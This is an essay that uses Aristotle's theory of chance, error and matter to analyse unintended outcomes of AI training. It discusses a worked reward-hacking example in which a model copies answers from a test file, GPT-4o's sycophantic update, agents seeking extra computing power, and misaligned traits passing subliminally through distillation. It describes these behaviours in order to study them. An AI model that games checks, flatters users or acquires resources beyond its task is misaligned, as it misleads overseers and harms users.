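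The other step concerns chance. Fourie describes spontaneous outcomes as occurring "without being for the sake of anything", though they may look purposeful. But in *Physics* II.5 (196b17–33), Aristotle places both luck and spontaneity among events that are for the sake of something, and denies only that they come about for the sake of *what actually results*. Aristotle does say in the *Posterior Analytics* that chance outcomes have no purpose, which gives Fourie some support, but Fourie cites the *Physics* for his description.

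Taken literally, Fourie's version would make every pointless coincidence spontaneous, including an eclipse during a bath. It would also include an unexpected clash of settings that fills a deployed AI system's log file with nonsense. Aristotle's condition excludes that clash because nobody would aim at such a result. A clash that gave the system access to extra computing power would meet the condition, since somebody could have wanted that. Fourie's main cases also meet it, because instrumental goals are useful by definition.

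### Whether the goals have to be there

The larger difficulty is the word "necessary". Suppose a developer tells an AI agent to run 1,000 simulations in five days on a machine that can run 100 a day. The agent can finish only 500, so it needs more computing power to reach its end. If the developer allows ten days, it needs no extra power. A second machine would still be useful, but Aristotle calls what is merely useful for an end "better thus" rather than necessary, and much of what people call instrumental goals seems to belong in that category. Other needs grow with time, as Fourie says. An agent with a month's work has to keep running for a month, while one that answers in a minute has little use for staying on afterwards.

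Even if the agent does need another machine to meet its deadline, it may not try to get one. It could instead report that the deadline is impossible. Which it does depends partly on what its training strengthened, just as a saw's hardness depends on the smith. If training scored finished tasks well and honest reports of failure badly, it could select for a tendency to acquire machines. Conditional necessity explains only why acquiring them would help.

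This weakens the contrast between managing and eliminating. A conditional necessity disappears with its condition, so a developer who extends the deadline has eliminated the need for a second machine in that task. Fourie's advice to shorten planning periods works the same way. Chance combinations are unpredictable, but that does not make them different from bugs, since programmers cannot predict every fault in ordinary software either and still remove the ones they find. Fourie's claim is stronger if he means that no single repair will remove instrumental goals in general, because new ends bring new requirements.

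### One skill with opposite uses

Some abilities can serve an end and its opposite. In *Metaphysics* IX.2, Aristotle says that heat can only heat, but medicine can produce both health and disease. An art rests on an account of its subject, and an account of health also reveals disease, because disease is the absence of health. A doctor who knows which dose of a drug will cure a patient is well placed to know which dose will kill him. Aristotle adds that the account applies to both "though not in the same way", since medicine is primarily about health. In IX.5 he says that desire or choice determines which one the doctor produces.

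Something similar may explain why Claude Mythos Preview can attack software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not "explicitly train" the model to do this, and the company attributes the ability to general improvements that also help the model repair software. To repair a flaw properly, a programmer has to understand how the program can go wrong, and an attacker relies on the same understanding.

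On that account, what the developers wanted requires only part of the skill. To write and repair difficult code, a model must understand how programs fail, so this knowledge is conditionally necessary. The model doesn't need to be able to complete an attack. An attack draws on the same knowledge and on the general ability to work through a long task unaided, which the developers wanted for other reasons.

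Skill at repairing flaws and skill at exploiting them do not always improve together. Carlini and colleagues recall that only a month earlier Anthropic had described a previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Shared knowledge can explain why progress in repair tends to help attackers, but not how much it helps them or when. The word "explicitly" also leaves open the possibility that training included exercises, such as hunting for bugs, that strengthened steps an attack needs, and people outside the company cannot check whether it did.

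Chance seems an unlikely explanation for Mythos Preview's cyber abilities. AISI has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023 and found that they were already improving rapidly before Mythos Preview, from a time when the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. We would expect this if the skill grows with general ability. Repeating one training recipe with new seeds would give stronger evidence, because the models AISI tracked differed in many ways and some developers may have trained theirs for security work.

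The earlier comparison likened the developers of Mythos Preview to Aristotle's confectioner, but their position is harder than his. He could have left out the honey and still made a good sweet. The developers can train a model to refuse to attack, or restrict who may use it, but they cannot teach it to repair serious flaws without teaching it how those flaws work.

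## When an unintended outcome is the maker's mistake

When a trained model develops a behaviour nobody wanted, its developers may have made a mistake. Aristotle discusses mistakes late in *Physics* II.8, while defending his view that nature works towards ends. A grammarian sometimes writes a word incorrectly, and a doctor sometimes pours out the wrong dose. These mistakes don't show that writing and medicine have no purpose, because both men were trying to do something and failed. Aristotle thinks nature can fail in the same way. He describes monstrous births as "failures in the purposive effort", in the translation that The Logic Museum prints beside the Greek.

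A few lines later, Aristotle gives an example of chance. A stranger arrives, pays a ransom and leaves, as if he had come for that purpose, though he came for some other reason. Error is in this respect the reverse of chance, since the doctor missed his aim and the stranger achieved something he had not aimed at.

One event can still be both a mistake and a piece of luck, because a result that fails its intended purpose may happen to serve another. Suppose a doctor means to give a patient ten drops of cough medicine but pours twenty, and the larger dose cures insomnia the patient had never mentioned. The doctor made a mistake in treating the cough, but the patient was lucky to get the larger dose.

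### Slips and bad targets

A developer can make a slip much like the doctor's. If she types a minus sign where she needed a plus, training may strengthen the worst answers instead of the best. Her plan was sound, and she only has to correct the sign.

A wrongly specified objective is a different sort of error. The code works as the developer intended, but it measures something slightly different from what she wants, so training can raise the score without producing the result she wanted. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the scoring.

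Suppose a developer wants a model to write programs that sort lists of numbers. A checker runs each program on ten lists and scores it by the share it sorts correctly. The model writes four programs. Three use ordinary sorting methods with small bugs, and they score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The fourth copies the answers from the developer's test file and scores 1.0, though it cannot sort any other list. In one common method of reinforcement learning, the update depends on how far each score is above or below the group's average, which here is 0.9. The cheating program scores 0.1 above average, so training makes programs like it more likely.

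The developer can fix the scoring by adding ten lists whose answers the programs cannot read. If the ordinary programs do equally well on the new lists, their scores stay the same, while the cheating program's score falls to 0.5. That is 0.275 below the new average of 0.775, so training makes such programs less likely.

In *Nicomachean Ethics* VI.4, Aristotle says that art involves making things with true reasoning, and a lack of art involves making them with false reasoning. The doctor who poured twenty drops reasoned correctly and then miscounted. The developer's fault was in her reasoning, because she falsely assumed that any program that passed her ten tests could sort. A skilled developer may make such an assumption once, but somebody who always treated the score as the goal would lack that part of the art.

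The cheating may also begin by chance. If only one program in ten thousand opens the answer file, the first one to do so is a rare event, and it is the sort of program that somebody might write in order to cheat. But once the reward strengthens this behavior, most repeats of the training would probably end with the same habit, provided that the model writes enough programs to come across the trick. The finished habit is then an error but not chance. If the model instead works out in words that reading the file will earn a high score, and then reads it for that reason, anyone who thinks that models can have aims should say that the model, rather than the developer, intended the trick.

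Better tests are one remedy for reward hacking. Another is inoculation prompting, which changes the training prompt and keeps the scoring the same. Developers ask for the behaviour they don't want during training, then drop the request when people use the model. In the sorting example, they might write in the training prompt that a program only has to pass the tests. They hope the model will learn to cheat only when asked. This resembles the teaching control in the research on emergent misalignment, where training on insecure code did not make a model hostile if the user had asked for such code.

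Anthropic credits the name to Tan and colleagues (2025), who found that the method can prevent emergent misalignment. It also cites Azarbal and colleagues (2025), who used the method during reinforcement learning to reduce reward hacking. In Anthropic's own experiments, prompts that brought out a behaviour more strongly tended to inoculate against it better, but the relationship was noisy, so developers may struggle to choose a good prompt in advance. Longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

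### Errors that makers can expect

Scholars disagree about whether nature's failures also happen by chance. Ross thought that a deformity could not be spontaneous, because it doesn't resemble the achievement of an end. Connell argues in *Aristotle's Explanations of Monstrous Births and Deformities in Generation of Animals* that monstrous births do come about by chance and have no proper cause, although people can predict where they are more likely.

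In the *Generation of Animals*, Aristotle says that monstrous births are relatively common in goats and sheep, which bear several young at once, and even more common in many-toed animals such as dogs. He says these animals are naturally prone to such births because several embryos in one womb can hamper each other's growth. The young of many-toed animals are also not fully developed at birth, which makes two more likely to grow together.

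Almost all many-toed animals have large litters, but the number of toes does not explain the number of young. Elephants have many toes and bear one calf at a time, while pigs have large litters without having many toes. Aristotle therefore explains the number of young by the animal's size and bodily heat. Connell concludes that a scientist who understands these features can say which animals are at risk of producing monsters, but cannot demonstrate why a particular monster occurs.

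Reward hacking is similar, in that a developer who leaves the answers where programs can read them has good reason to expect cheating, even if she can't predict which trick the model will find. She also has to distinguish the cause of cheating from features that merely accompany it. If most of the cheating she has seen was in programming tasks, she may blame programming, when the risk exists in any task where a model can score well without doing the work.

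Ross and Connell can both be partly right about such cases. A cheating program has no proper cause in the developer's skill, so it is incidental to what she was trying to make. Unlike most deformities, it also achieves something a cheat might want. On Ross's stricter view, an error counts as chance only when its result has such a use. His view fits the conditions in *Physics* II.5–6 better, because they require that a chance outcome could have been for an end.

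Familiar errors can stop looking like errors. Aristotle mentions a vine called "smoky" that bears black grapes so often that nobody regards them as monstrous. Connell argues that conjoined births in many-toed animals also seem less monstrous because they are frequent, but that they are no less monstrous in fact. Similarly, people may come to see it as normal for language models to make things up, but a false answer to a factual question still misses what the developers were aiming at.

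### Misfortune, mistake and injustice

If developers can expect some errors, we can ask how far they are to blame for them. Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics* V.8, grades the harms that people do to each other, partly by what the person who did the harm could have expected:

- Harm contrary to reasonable expectation is a misfortune. (W. D. Ross's translation has "misadventure".)
- Harm that was not contrary to reasonable expectation, but involved no vice, is a mistake. In one of Aristotle's examples of acting in ignorance, somebody throws a thing meaning only to prick a person and wounds him.
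- Harm that somebody does knowingly but without deliberating, for instance in anger, is an act of injustice, though it doesn't make him an unjust man.
- Harm that somebody does by choice, after deliberating, is the act of an unjust and vicious man.

Aristotle adds a second test, based on where the harm began. In Ross's version, a man makes a mistake "when the fault originates in him" and is the victim of an accident when the origin lies outside him. *Book 5* has "starting-point" instead of "fault". Developers choose the data and the reward, so the starting-point of almost anything a model does arguably lies in them. On that wording, a harm that nobody could have expected would be a misfortune by the first test, reasonable expectation, and a mistake by the second. Ross's wording avoids this conflict, because a developer who had no reason to expect a harm was not at fault. Reasonable expectation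 is therefore the more useful test for training.

Aristotle also says that mistakes are excusable if people make them because of ignorance, not merely in ignorance. A man who strikes somebody in an unnatural passion may not know whom he is hitting, but he strikes because of the passion, so his ignorance is no excuse. Similarly, a developer who ignored the risk because she was determined to launch first could not blame the harm on ignorance alone.

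This passage is about individuals. Applying it to a company is a reconstruction, and a complicated one, because one employee may know something that another does not.

### The update that flattered people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

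The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes the company's earlier statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

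This was an error of the second kind, a bad target. The new reward measured whether people liked an answer when they read it, but OpenAI wanted answers that would help them, and it explicitly discourages sycophancy in its published guidelines for its models. Somebody could aim at this outcome, since a company that wanted to keep its users coming back might train a model to flatter them. But it probably was not chance, because if the rewards consistently favoured agreeable answers, we would expect most repeats of the training to produce a flattering model. OpenAI does not mention any repeats in its account, and it calls its explanation an early assessment.

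The harm was arguably a misfortune. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The experts who tried it by hand before the launch did not name sycophancy as a problem. OpenAI says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this a primary focus. OpenAI therefore had less reason to expect serious harm than to expect flattery.

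But the good results are weak evidence that nobody could have expected flattery, because none of the tests used to decide on the launch measured it. A trial that asks whether users like a model may favour one that flatters them. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. It was also researching emotional reliance, but had not yet made this part of its pre-launch checks. Some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and others were concerned about its tone. The company considered holding the update back because of these comments, but launched it because users had responded well. It now says that this was "the wrong call". It was also reasonable to expect that some users would ask for personal advice when they were vulnerable, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

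"Mistake" therefore fits better than "misfortune". Injustice would require OpenAI to have known that it was doing harm, and deliberating about the launch does not mean it chose the harm that followed. If the company had learned what the model was doing and kept it because flattery was popular, the case would belong to one of Aristotle's last two grades. This judgment depends on OpenAI's own account, and a company has an interest in describing its failures as honest mistakes. But OpenAI also admits there to warnings that outsiders might never have heard about.

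### How luck turns into art

The testers who felt that something was off could not say what it was. In *Metaphysics* I.1, Aristotle describes people like this as having experience but not art. A person with experience knows that a remedy helped Callias, Socrates and others with a certain disease, while a person with the art knows which constitution the remedy suits and can teach this. But Aristotle says that people with experience often succeed where people with only a theory fail, since a doctor has to cure a particular patient. OpenAI seems to have learned much the same lesson, because it promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let testers' judgements block a launch even when the measurements look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its checks, which lets other people test for what the testers had sensed.

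Earlier in the same chapter, Aristotle quotes Polus, a teacher of rhetoric, who said that "experience made art", but "inexperience luck". In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he quotes a similar line from the tragic poet Agathon, that art loves luck and luck loves art. (Ross has "chance" here, but the Greek word is *tuchê*.) Aristotle means that both deal with things that could turn out otherwise. A triangle's angles always add up to two right angles, so neither skill nor luck is involved. Pottery has room for both, since a bowl may crack in the kiln or come out with a beautiful glaze that the potter didn't plan.

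If the potter notices what he did differently that day, he can try it again, and after enough successful firings he can produce the glaze whenever he wants. By then he is relying on experience rather than luck, even if he doesn't know why the method works. He has the art in the strict sense only when he can explain the glaze and adapt the method to a new clay.

The developer whose small models occasionally learned to solve anagrams could go through the same stages. The first time, the ability is luck. Once she has seen that large models nearly always acquire it, she can train a large model to get it. If she also finds out what the successful small models had in common, and why it helped, she can teach somebody else to produce the ability in a small one. Researchers have done something similar with emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues found by accident and other groups have since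 produced deliberately and learned to reduce.

Taken literally, Polus's saying makes luck depend on what the maker knows. That conflicts with *Physics* II.5, where an outcome that follows from its cause for the most part isn't luck, even if it surprises the maker. In-context learning, for example, arises regularly from training on varied text, so it was not a chance product of that training even when developers first noticed it, though their discovery of it may have been lucky. With that experience, they could choose varied text for the sake of the ability in later training runs, where it counts as a product of their art.

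### Saying "unintended" a second time

A developer who reuses a training recipe and calls one of its known effects unintended may mean that she did not expect it or that she did not aim at it. The first claim is not believable if she knew about the earlier result. The second can still be true, just as a builder may know that a tall house will block his neighbour's light but want only the extra rooms.

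Knowledge changes how Aristotle would grade a harm. Suppose a second company had added a thumbs-up reward to its training in 2026, with no test for flattery, and had released a model that flattered people into bad decisions. The company could truthfully say it had aimed only to satisfy users. But OpenAI had published its account in May 2025, so the company could hardly call the harm a misfortune. If its staff hadn't read the account, the harm would be at best a mistake. If they had read it, seen the flattery in their own model and released it anyway, they would have done the harm knowingly.

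The same reasoning applies to abilities that are not errors. One example is Claude Mythos Preview's skill at attacking software, which Anthropic attributes to general improvements. If the company makes similar improvements to a later model, it can again say that it did not train for attacks, but it will have good reason to expect the skill. If its developers begin to choose training data partly because the data improve that skill, perhaps to help people who defend software, the skill is no longer unintended.

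## What the matter contributes

When a bowl comes out of the kiln with a glaze the potter didn't plan, the clay may have contributed as much to the result as she did. Aristotle gives matter a part in every surprise of this kind. In *Metaphysics* VI.2 (1027a13–15), he says that because matter can be otherwise than it usually is, it must be the cause of the accidental.

One of Aristotle's examples in that chapter is that honey-water helps a patient with a fever for the most part, so there must be some patients it doesn't help. The art of medicine cannot produce these exceptions, since he holds that no art corresponds to accidental results. He doesn't say what does produce them, but he probably means that they come from the patient's body, which usually responds to honey-water in one way but can respond in another.

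Matter in this role explains only how an exception is possible, not which patient will be the exception. If the doctor discovered that honey-water always failed at the new moon, he would have found a second rule, because Aristotle says that whatever happens then also happens always or for the most part.

### Health and houses

Matter has a larger role in *Metaphysics* VII.9, where Aristotle asks why health can come about spontaneously as well as by art, while a house cannot. A doctor rubs a patient to produce warmth, which is part of health or leads to it. A body can also grow warm without a doctor, but bricks and stones never begin to form a house by themselves.

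Stones can move by themselves in Aristotle's physics, since they fall without anyone pushing them. But they cannot move in the way that building requires, just as many things that move themselves cannot dance. A product can therefore arise without the art only if its matter can begin the change that the art would have caused.

Aristotle explains spontaneous generation in the same way. Seed usually sets an animal's matter developing, but he thinks some matter can move itself in the way seed would have moved it. Biologists stopped believing in spontaneous generation long ago, but the distinction between the two sorts of matter doesn't depend on it.

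In VI.2, matter allows a departure from what usually happens, whereas in VII.9 it has a readiness of its own and the result can be quite regular. Both have rough counterparts in training, although the matching is a reconstruction. The 2 small models in 20 that learned to solve anagrams are exceptions, like the patients whom honey-water doesn't help. The "toxic persona" that fine-tuning on insecure code seems to strengthen is more like the body's warmth, because it was already in the model before fine-tuning and was part of the eventual result.

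### Candidates for the matter of a network

To use either idea, we have to say what the matter of a neural network is, and nearly everything that goes into training could count. In *The Relation between Matter and Form in Artefacts*, Papandreou (2023) explains Aristotle's distinction between remote and proximate matter, which helps to sort the candidates. The remote matter of a house is the elements it ultimately consists of, such as earth and fire. Everything else on Earth consists of them too, so naming them doesn't explain anything about houses in particular. The proximate matter is the bricks and timber, which need only the builder's work to become a house.

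By that standard, the hardware is remote matter. Every network depends on chips, but the same chips can run any network or other software, and a trained network can move to other chips and keep its abilities. The best argument for including the hardware is that it may leave traces in the network. Chips round off their arithmetic, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) lists such inaccuracy among the possible sources of meaningless connections in a network.

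The architecture is a better candidate for the matter, because it limits what training can produce. Aristotle says in *Metaphysics* VIII.4 that nobody can make a saw out of wool. Similarly, training cannot teach a network to learn from examples in its prompt if its architecture gives it no access to earlier words. But developers design the architecture, so it seems closer to the plan of a house than to the bricks.

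In pretraining, the starting weights are the best candidate for the matter. They can take on a huge range of arrangements, training turns them directly into the finished weights, and nobody chose their values. Papandreou points out that the matter of an artefact, such as the wood in a box, usually stays much the same and is easy to recognise afterwards, while the matter of a living thing changes as the thing develops. In this respect the starting weights are more like the matter of an animal than like bricks, because nobody could work them out by looking at the finished network.

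The training data are harder to classify, since they are partly like bricks and partly like a pattern to copy. Different text produces a network with different abilities, but the finished network doesn't contain the text as a wall contains bricks, except for passages it has memorised. The data seem more like a seed, which Aristotle says in *Metaphysics* VII.9 works in the same way as art, because it has the form potentially.

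For fine-tuning, the proximate matter is the base model. It can serve as matter even though it already has form, since it can add and write French. Planks have a form too, and a builder still uses them as matter. One common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of numbers, called an adapter, whose effect adds to theirs. A developer who removes the adapter has the base model back, much as a sculptor gets his bronze back by melting down the statue.

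The proximate matter changes with the stage of training. It is the network with its starting weights in pretraining, the base model in fine-tuning, and usually a fine-tuned model in reinforcement learning. By the last stage, the random starting weights are remote matter, as clay is for a brick house.

### Same method, different matter

Aristotle also suggests how to find out whether matter makes a difference. In *Metaphysics* XII.2, he criticises Anaxagoras, who thought all things were together until Mind set them in order. Aristotle objects that "reason is one" (in the translation printed by The Logic Museum), so if matter were also one, only one thing would have come to be instead of many.

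One way to test what the matter contributes is to hold the method fixed, vary the matter and see whether the outcome changes. This experiment is a reconstruction. A potter could put the same glaze on two bowls made of different clays and fire them together. If only one bowl turns blue, the difference comes from the clay. But the clay didn't necessarily make the blue by itself, because another glaze might have left both bowls brown. If both bowls turn blue, the clay may still have been necessary. Papandreou notes that, for Aristotle, the same art can make a couch from wood or stone, but either material has to be able to bear a person's weight.

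Research on emergent misalignment has provided a rough version of this test. Training on the same insecure code made GPT-4.1 far more hostile than GPT-4o-mini, but the two models differ in many ways, most of which OpenAI hasn't published. Experiments on subliminal learning come closer to what the test requires.

### Owls from numbers

Subliminal learning occurs when one model acquires a trait from another by training on data with no apparent connection to the trait. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues first described it in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published the journal version in 2026.

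Researchers gave one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the teacher, a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy, the student, on these lists, which did not mention owls, and asked it for its favourite animal. According to *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*, a report by the Spanish news agency EFE on the journal version of the study, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time. A student whose teacher had no favourite animal named it 12% of the time.

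The effect also occurred with other animals and with trees. When the teacher was misaligned, its student encouraged crime and violence, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations. Abilities can pass between models too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a teacher to count letters. A student trained on this teacher's answers to ordinary instructions became better at counting letters, while a control student stayed at the base model's accuracy of 26.6%.

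The researchers in these experiments were looking for the transfer. But companies often train one model on another's outputs, a method called distillation, to get a cheaper model with similar skills. A developer who did this could pass on a trait unintentionally, and she wouldn't find it by checking the data for mentions of it.

Cloud and colleagues found that the transfer occurred mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model, so by the test, the trait depended on the matter.

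### Why a shared start matters

Part of the explanation is mathematical. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) summarises a theory by Cloud and colleagues. The theory predicts that if a student starts from the same or nearly the same weights as its teacher, one gradient step towards the teacher's outputs will also move the student towards the teacher's trait.

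A made-up network with two weights shows why. Its output on unrelated inputs is the first weight minus the second. Its trait score, which measures how much it favours owls, is the second weight plus five times the first. The teacher takes one gradient step that raises the trait score, and this also slightly changes its output on unrelated inputs. Each student then takes one gradient step to match that output.

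| | First weight | Second weight | Unrelated output | Trait score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 3.52 |
| Student from the shared start | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 3.16 |
| A different start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.80 |
| Student from the different start | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 2.56 |

Both students now match the teacher's unrelated output exactly, but the first favours owls more than it did before and the second favours them less. The first student's output initially differed from the teacher's only because of the step that raised the teacher's trait score. Its own gain is not accidental, since it is proportional to the square of that difference (25 × 0.08² = 0.16), which cannot be negative. The second student's output differed partly because it started from a different point, so matching the teacher could have raised or lowered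 its trait score.

The theory covers a single training step, but real training takes many, and the student's weights soon differ from the ones it shared with the teacher. Kitkana and Arora therefore studied longer training in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that don't represent anything. The teacher learned to classify digits with the first ten. The student started from the same weights and learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise.

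Across 100 seeds, the students then read an average of about 55% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Their updates pointed only very slightly in the direction that improves digit-reading, but did so on about 78% of the steps. When the researchers removed this component from the updates, accuracy fell to 10%, but the students still matched the spare outputs just as well.

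In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that a language model's preference, such as a love of cats, comes mainly from a single direction in its activations. Pushing the activations in that direction makes the model favour cats and slightly alters which numbers it writes. The change in the numbers depends on the quirks of that particular model. A student model with the same quirks can learn the direction from the numbers and acquire the preference with it, but a student with different quirks will learn little of the preference from them.

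Hadley and Gultepe tested the importance of these quirks by adding more. They put random noise into a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the preference passed through meaningful associations, such as a link between cats, their nine lives and the number nine, noise should have weakened the effect. Instead, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Meta's Llama. Hadley and Gultepe say this doesn't prove noise is the only carrier. But connections that nobody designed, and that could easily have been different, fit well with what Aristotle calls matter in VI.2.

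### Students with a different base model

The most direct version of the test trains students with different base models on the same number sequences. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports such a comparison, using a million sequences that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote when told to love cats. After training with the same settings, Qwen students named the cat in 57% to 80% of their answers, while Llama students did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one run, but a smaller experiment with two seeds per student found the same gap.

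Qwen and Llama have different architectures, starting weights and pretraining data, so this comparison can't show which of these matters. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated them with small models that share only some of these features. They looked for students that gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The table shows how often this happened with Pythia models of 160 million parameters, and how far the probability typically rose in those students.

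| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| The whole base model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Sharing the whole base model makes by far the biggest difference. In Pythia, the starting weights matter more than the order of the data, but in OLMo, another family of models, pairs that shared only their starting weights did no better than pairs that shared neither starting weights nor pretraining text (37% in both cases). Even in the last row, more students beat every control than chance would explain. Tang and colleagues also found some transfer between models of different sizes and architectures, so none of the features they tested is necessary for transfer.

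These results show that subliminal learning can occur even when the teacher and student don't start from the same weights, contrary to the strongest reading of the earlier work. They are consistent with the theory, which gives a condition under which the trait should pass to the student but doesn't rule out other ways for it to pass.

Changing the training method while keeping the base model fixed also has large effects. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained Qwen students on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, and varied the rank of the adapter, which determines how many parameters it has. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers. After training, the students mentioned them in 1% of answers at rank 2, about 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256.

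The instructions at the start of a conversation also mattered. When these told the student models that they were ChatGPT in both training and testing, wolves appeared in up to 98% of answers, but when the researchers tested the same models with Qwen's usual instructions, the rate was about 1% or less.

Nief and colleagues found no transfer when training changed all the weights instead of an adapter, and concluded that the effect is an artefact of LoRA. That seems too strong, because Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia by changing all the weights. Results for Llama 3.1 also conflict. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in it, but Hadley and Gultepe, who chose their training settings separately for each model, found that their Llama students named the target animal almost every time when the teacher got its preference from written instructions.

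The base model therefore contributes a great deal, but only together with a suitable method. If the settings are right and the teacher and student share a base model, the transfer can be too regular to count as chance. The student is then closer to the recovering body in VII.9 than to the fever patients in VI.2, because it can respond to the numbers in the required way. Unlike the body, it doesn't start the change, because it needs the teacher's data. Aristotle's remarks about seed fit this part better. He says a parent and its offspring in a sense share a name, and here a teacher that prefers owls produces a student that prefers them too.

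### An earlier maker's work

The analogy fails because a base model is itself a product of art, whereas nobody made stone heavy or gave the human body its ability to warm itself. The model's dispositions may therefore be an earlier maker's work. A developer who attributes an unwanted behavior to the base model may be shifting responsibility to whoever trained it, which is sometimes another team in her own company.

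If a wall collapses because the bricks were badly fired, the builder can reasonably blame the brickmaker. But people know what bricks should do and can test for it, whereas a base model may have dispositions that nobody has thought to look for.

The readiness to learn subliminally seems to be one of these. Tang and colleagues compared copies of the same models saved at different points in pretraining. In Pythia, passing on a preference through numbers worked only weakly with the early copies and much better with later ones. The abilities to transmit and to acquire a preference also developed separately. The copy of one model saved after 85,000 steps worked better as a teacher than as a student. An untrained network is less ready than a pretrained one to absorb a preference for dogs from a list of numbers. Most of that readiness comes from pretraining, and people chose the text and the objective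 for pretraining.

They presumably didn't choose them for that purpose, so the base model's readiness is also an unintended outcome, and we can ask the same question about it that we asked about the student's love of owls. One stage further back are the random starting weights, and even there somebody decided how widely the values should vary.

A developer who wants to avoid passing on a hidden trait can choose a student with a different base model from the teacher's. Evidence from number lists suggests that this usually makes the transfer much weaker but doesn't rule it out. The choice may also make distillation less effective. Kitkana and Arora note that distillation often works better when the student starts from weights derived from the teacher.

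## Whether unintended capabilities belong to the art, the matter or neither

At the end of *Metaphysics* VI.3, Aristotle asks whether we should trace chance outcomes back to matter, to a purpose or to a source of motion. He says the question needs careful thought but doesn't answer it. The same question arises about the 2 out of 20 small models that learned to solve anagrams. Their ability depends partly on the developer's skill and partly on the random weights they started from. But saying that the ability *belongs* to one of these means that this one is the proper cause, the one that explains the ability. Aristotle's other remarks suggest several answers, though any argument about neural networks based on them is a reconstruction.

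### Chance comes after mind and nature

Near the end of *Physics* II.6 (198a5–13), Aristotle argues that luck and spontaneity come after mind and nature as causes. They bring about incidentally the sort of result that mind or nature might have brought about, and nothing incidental is prior to a proper cause. He is answering people who attributed the heavens to spontaneity. Even if they were right, he says, mind and nature would still be prior causes of the universe and of many things in it.

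The man who got his money at the market shows what this priority amounts to. His luck depended on his shopping trip, but the trip didn't depend on his luck, since he could have done his shopping and met nobody. Someone who wants to credit the developers' art can build on this:

1. Every chance outcome depends on a proper cause, either mind or nature.
2. In training, that proper cause is the developers' art.
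3. Every chance outcome of training therefore depends on their art.
4. So every chance outcome of training belongs to their art.

The second step leaves out nature. Fourie points out that silicon conducts electricity and hardware gives off heat because of what they are, whatever ends people impose on them. We can correct the step by saying that the art is *one* of the prior causes, since no trained network would exist without it.

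The fourth step is a bigger problem, because something can depend on an art without being its product. The payment at the market depended on the man's wish to shop, yet collecting debts is not part of shopping. Aristotle also denies that the art of building produces the pleasure or harm that a finished house brings, though neither would exist without a builder. If the fourth step were sound, everything that followed from a house would belong to the art of building, and the distinction between proper and incidental causes would be useless for anything people make.

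Someone who holds that unintended capabilities belong to the art could limit the claim to those that arise regularly. In 19 of 20 runs, the developer's large models learned to solve anagrams, so her recipe produces that ability for the most part, and the recipe is her work. This claim is more plausible, but it no longer relies on the priority of mind. It also conflicts with Aristotle's definition of art as a disposition that reasons truly about making, because a developer who doesn't know that her recipe leads to anagram-solving isn't reasoning about anagrams. Although her recipe regularly produces the ability, her art does so only once she knows of the connection and uses it.

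### What the art did not put there

The argument for assigning unintended capabilities to the matter starts from the premise that a thing can only come from something able to become it. If a network acquires an ability that the art didn't aim to give it, its matter must still have been able to take on that ability, so the ability belongs to the matter.

*Physics* II.6 seems to count against assigning unintended capabilities to the matter. Aristotle puts luck and spontaneity among the sources of change, which include the builder of a house but not its bricks, because some natural or intelligent agent is always at work. But he also calls matter the cause of the accidental. The two remarks are compatible if matter makes the unusual result possible and an agent brings it about.

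Matter makes too many results possible. Training can move any weight up or down, so all 20 of the small starting networks could in principle have learned to solve anagrams, but only 2 did. Since all 20 had this capacity, it can't explain why those 2 succeeded and the others failed.

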